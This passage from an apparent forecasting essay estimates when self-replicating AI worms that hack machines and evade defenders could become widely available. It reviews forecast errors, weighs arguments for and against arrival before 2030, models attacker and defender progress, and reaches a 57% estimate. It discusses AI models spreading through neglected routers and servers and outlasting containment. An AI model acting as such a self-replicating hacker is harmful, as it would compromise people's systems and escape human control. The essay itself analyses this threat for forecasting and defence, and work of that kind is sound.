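In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The table gives some of Todd's examples.

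| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
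| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two rows were above average, so most people did even worse.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

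There are several reasons not to assume automatically that every current forecast is too late.

Most of the errors have one cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A single surprise like this makes dozens of forecasts wrong in the same direction, so their errors are not independent. Todd had corrected for the speedup by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate. The doubling times of 3.6 and 4.7 months come from the faster period, so a forecaster who uses them and also subtracts a year for past underestimates counts the same evidence twice.

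Forecasters can also overcorrect, so extrapolating from their recent revisions can mislead. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, shows that three *AI 2027* authors moved their dates for a superhuman coder later during 2025, and that two of them moved their dates earlier again in early 2026. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within a few months Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

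The errors were also concentrated in tasks with clear answers. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The scenario with 100,000 rogue AIs was far too early. Stage three falls between these kinds of forecast, because breaking into a machine has a clear result but surviving on it depends on what other people do. The record therefore supports early dates for the hacking skill more than for lasting spread.

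### The case for arrival before 2030

The best argument for arrival before 2030 is that the most capable models have a lot of time left to improve. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they will double 6.4 times in the 30 months to the end of May 2029, growing more than 80-fold. A horizon of one working week would become about a year and a half of work. Even at eight months per doubling, it would reach 13 weeks. Anyone who doubts that stage three will arrive has to believe that this much improvement won't be enough, or that progress will slow sharply.

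Self-replicating AI may not require much smarter models. *The next ecology*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the main advantage of today's models so far is that they are already faster than people and much better at coordinating in swarms. It predicts "an internet full of self-replicating hackers" before AI that is brilliant at everything. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the point about coordination.

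Open-weight models then follow after a short delay. In August, Kokotajlo and colleagues doubted that open-weight models were only four months behind, because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview, from April. In September, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close. People who expect arrival before 2030 can also point out that nobody has to make a stage-three worm easy to use, since one capable person can build the harness and post it. Air and colleagues warn that containment gets much harder once self-replication works on cheap, common hardware.

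Attackers also get many attempts. If 20 groups each released a worm with a 10% chance of lasting growth, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 88%. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a defence that works against one worm may work against the others.

### The case against

The doubters could be right if each obstacle adds only a moderate delay. If stage three takes ten working weeks of human effort and horizons double every 4.7 months, the frontier date is March 2028. Allowing an extra year for messy work moves it to March 2029. If the lag then grows to nine months, as Ahmed reports it could, wide availability would come in December 2029, and one more month's delay would push it into 2030.

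Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google is the best argument for allowing a lot of extra time. A worm must also work for months with no person there to notice when it has misunderstood something.

Restrictions on release could also lengthen the lag. If Webster is right about what might lead Beijing to restrict open models, a serious stage-two outbreak in 2027 or 2028 could delay stage three by persuading governments to act before the more capable models are public.

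Jamieson O'Reilly's doubts about undefended test networks also count against an early date. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Security teams have decades of experience with worms, and they tend to put more effort into stopping those that do more damage. They might ignore a worm that quietly ran small scams, but governments and every large security company would try to stop one that shut down hospitals.

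A worm would also compete with human criminals, who want the same poorly guarded GPUs and can use better models on rented servers to find them. As the GPUs become more valuable, their owners will guard them more carefully.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend a broader version of this view. They expect AI's effects to depend on how people and institutions adopt it and adapt to it, a process that usually takes decades, and they prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting models. They don't give a date for self-replicating AI. If they are right, defenders will have time to use the same technology, and a new ability shown on a benchmark won't quickly lead to an uncontrollable outbreak.

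### Does stage three get harder as models get better?

The two sides disagree most about whether the difficulty of stage three stays fixed. Forecasters who base their dates on time horizons assume that outlasting defenders takes a fixed amount of skill, which models will eventually have. The other side argues that defenders will have better AI too, so the skill required will keep rising.

This is easy to add to the calculation. If models' time horizon doubles every D months and the horizon that stage three requires doubles every E months, the gap between them halves every

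1 ÷ (1 ÷ D − 1 ÷ E) months

Take D as 4.7 months and suppose that models need a horizon ten times longer than today's.

| The requirement doubles every | The gap halves every | Frontier date |
|---|---|---|
| never | 4.7 months | March 2028 |
| 24 months | 5.8 months | June 2028 |
| 12 months | 7.7 months | January 2029 |
| 6 months | 21.7 months | November 2032 |
| 4.7 months | never | never |

Slow improvement in defence hardly changes the date. Defence has to improve almost as fast as attack before the date moves well beyond 2030.

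On well-run networks, the capability a worm needs might keep rising, because defenders there get the best models first and can repair a flaw permanently, while the worm has to keep finding new ones. But an outbreak doesn't need those networks. It could spread through old routers, forgotten servers and television boxes, whose security doesn't improve, so the capability needed to break into them is closer to fixed. The main obstacle is that these devices can run only small models, but small models are improving quickly. Those who expect arrival before 2030 therefore seem to have the better argument, although a worm confined to neglected devices would grow more slowly and do less harm than the one most people imagine.

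### The odds

A rough probability needs only three inputs. F is the chance that the most capable models reach stage three before June 2029, B is the chance that a ban keeps such models from being published before 2030, and K is the chance that a leak defeats the ban. Then

chance of wide availability before 2030 = F × (1 − B × (1 − K))

A reasonable value for F is 65%, since four of the six frontier dates fall before June 2029 with the two faster doubling times and a year's allowance for messy work. A value of about 15% seems right for B, far below LEAP's 50%, because a ban would have to include China. K can be 20%, because leaks of leading models have been rare and a ban might last only a year or two before 2030. These values give a 57% chance of arrival before 2030.

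| Input changed | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| F is 30% | 26% |
| F is 90% | 79% |
| B is 0% | 65% |
| B is 50% | 39% |
| K is 5% | 56% |
| K is 50% | 60% |
| Lag is 4 months instead of 7 | 60% |
| Lag is 12 months instead of 7 | 53% |

The last two rows assume that each month of extra lag lowers F by one percentage point. On the same assumption, the chance reaches 50% in the spring of 2029.

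A reader who thinks defenders will keep pace with attackers would set F near 30%, and one who shares Christiano's or Clark's view of the next two years would set it near 90%. No plausible change to the lag or the chance of a leak would close the gap between their estimates.
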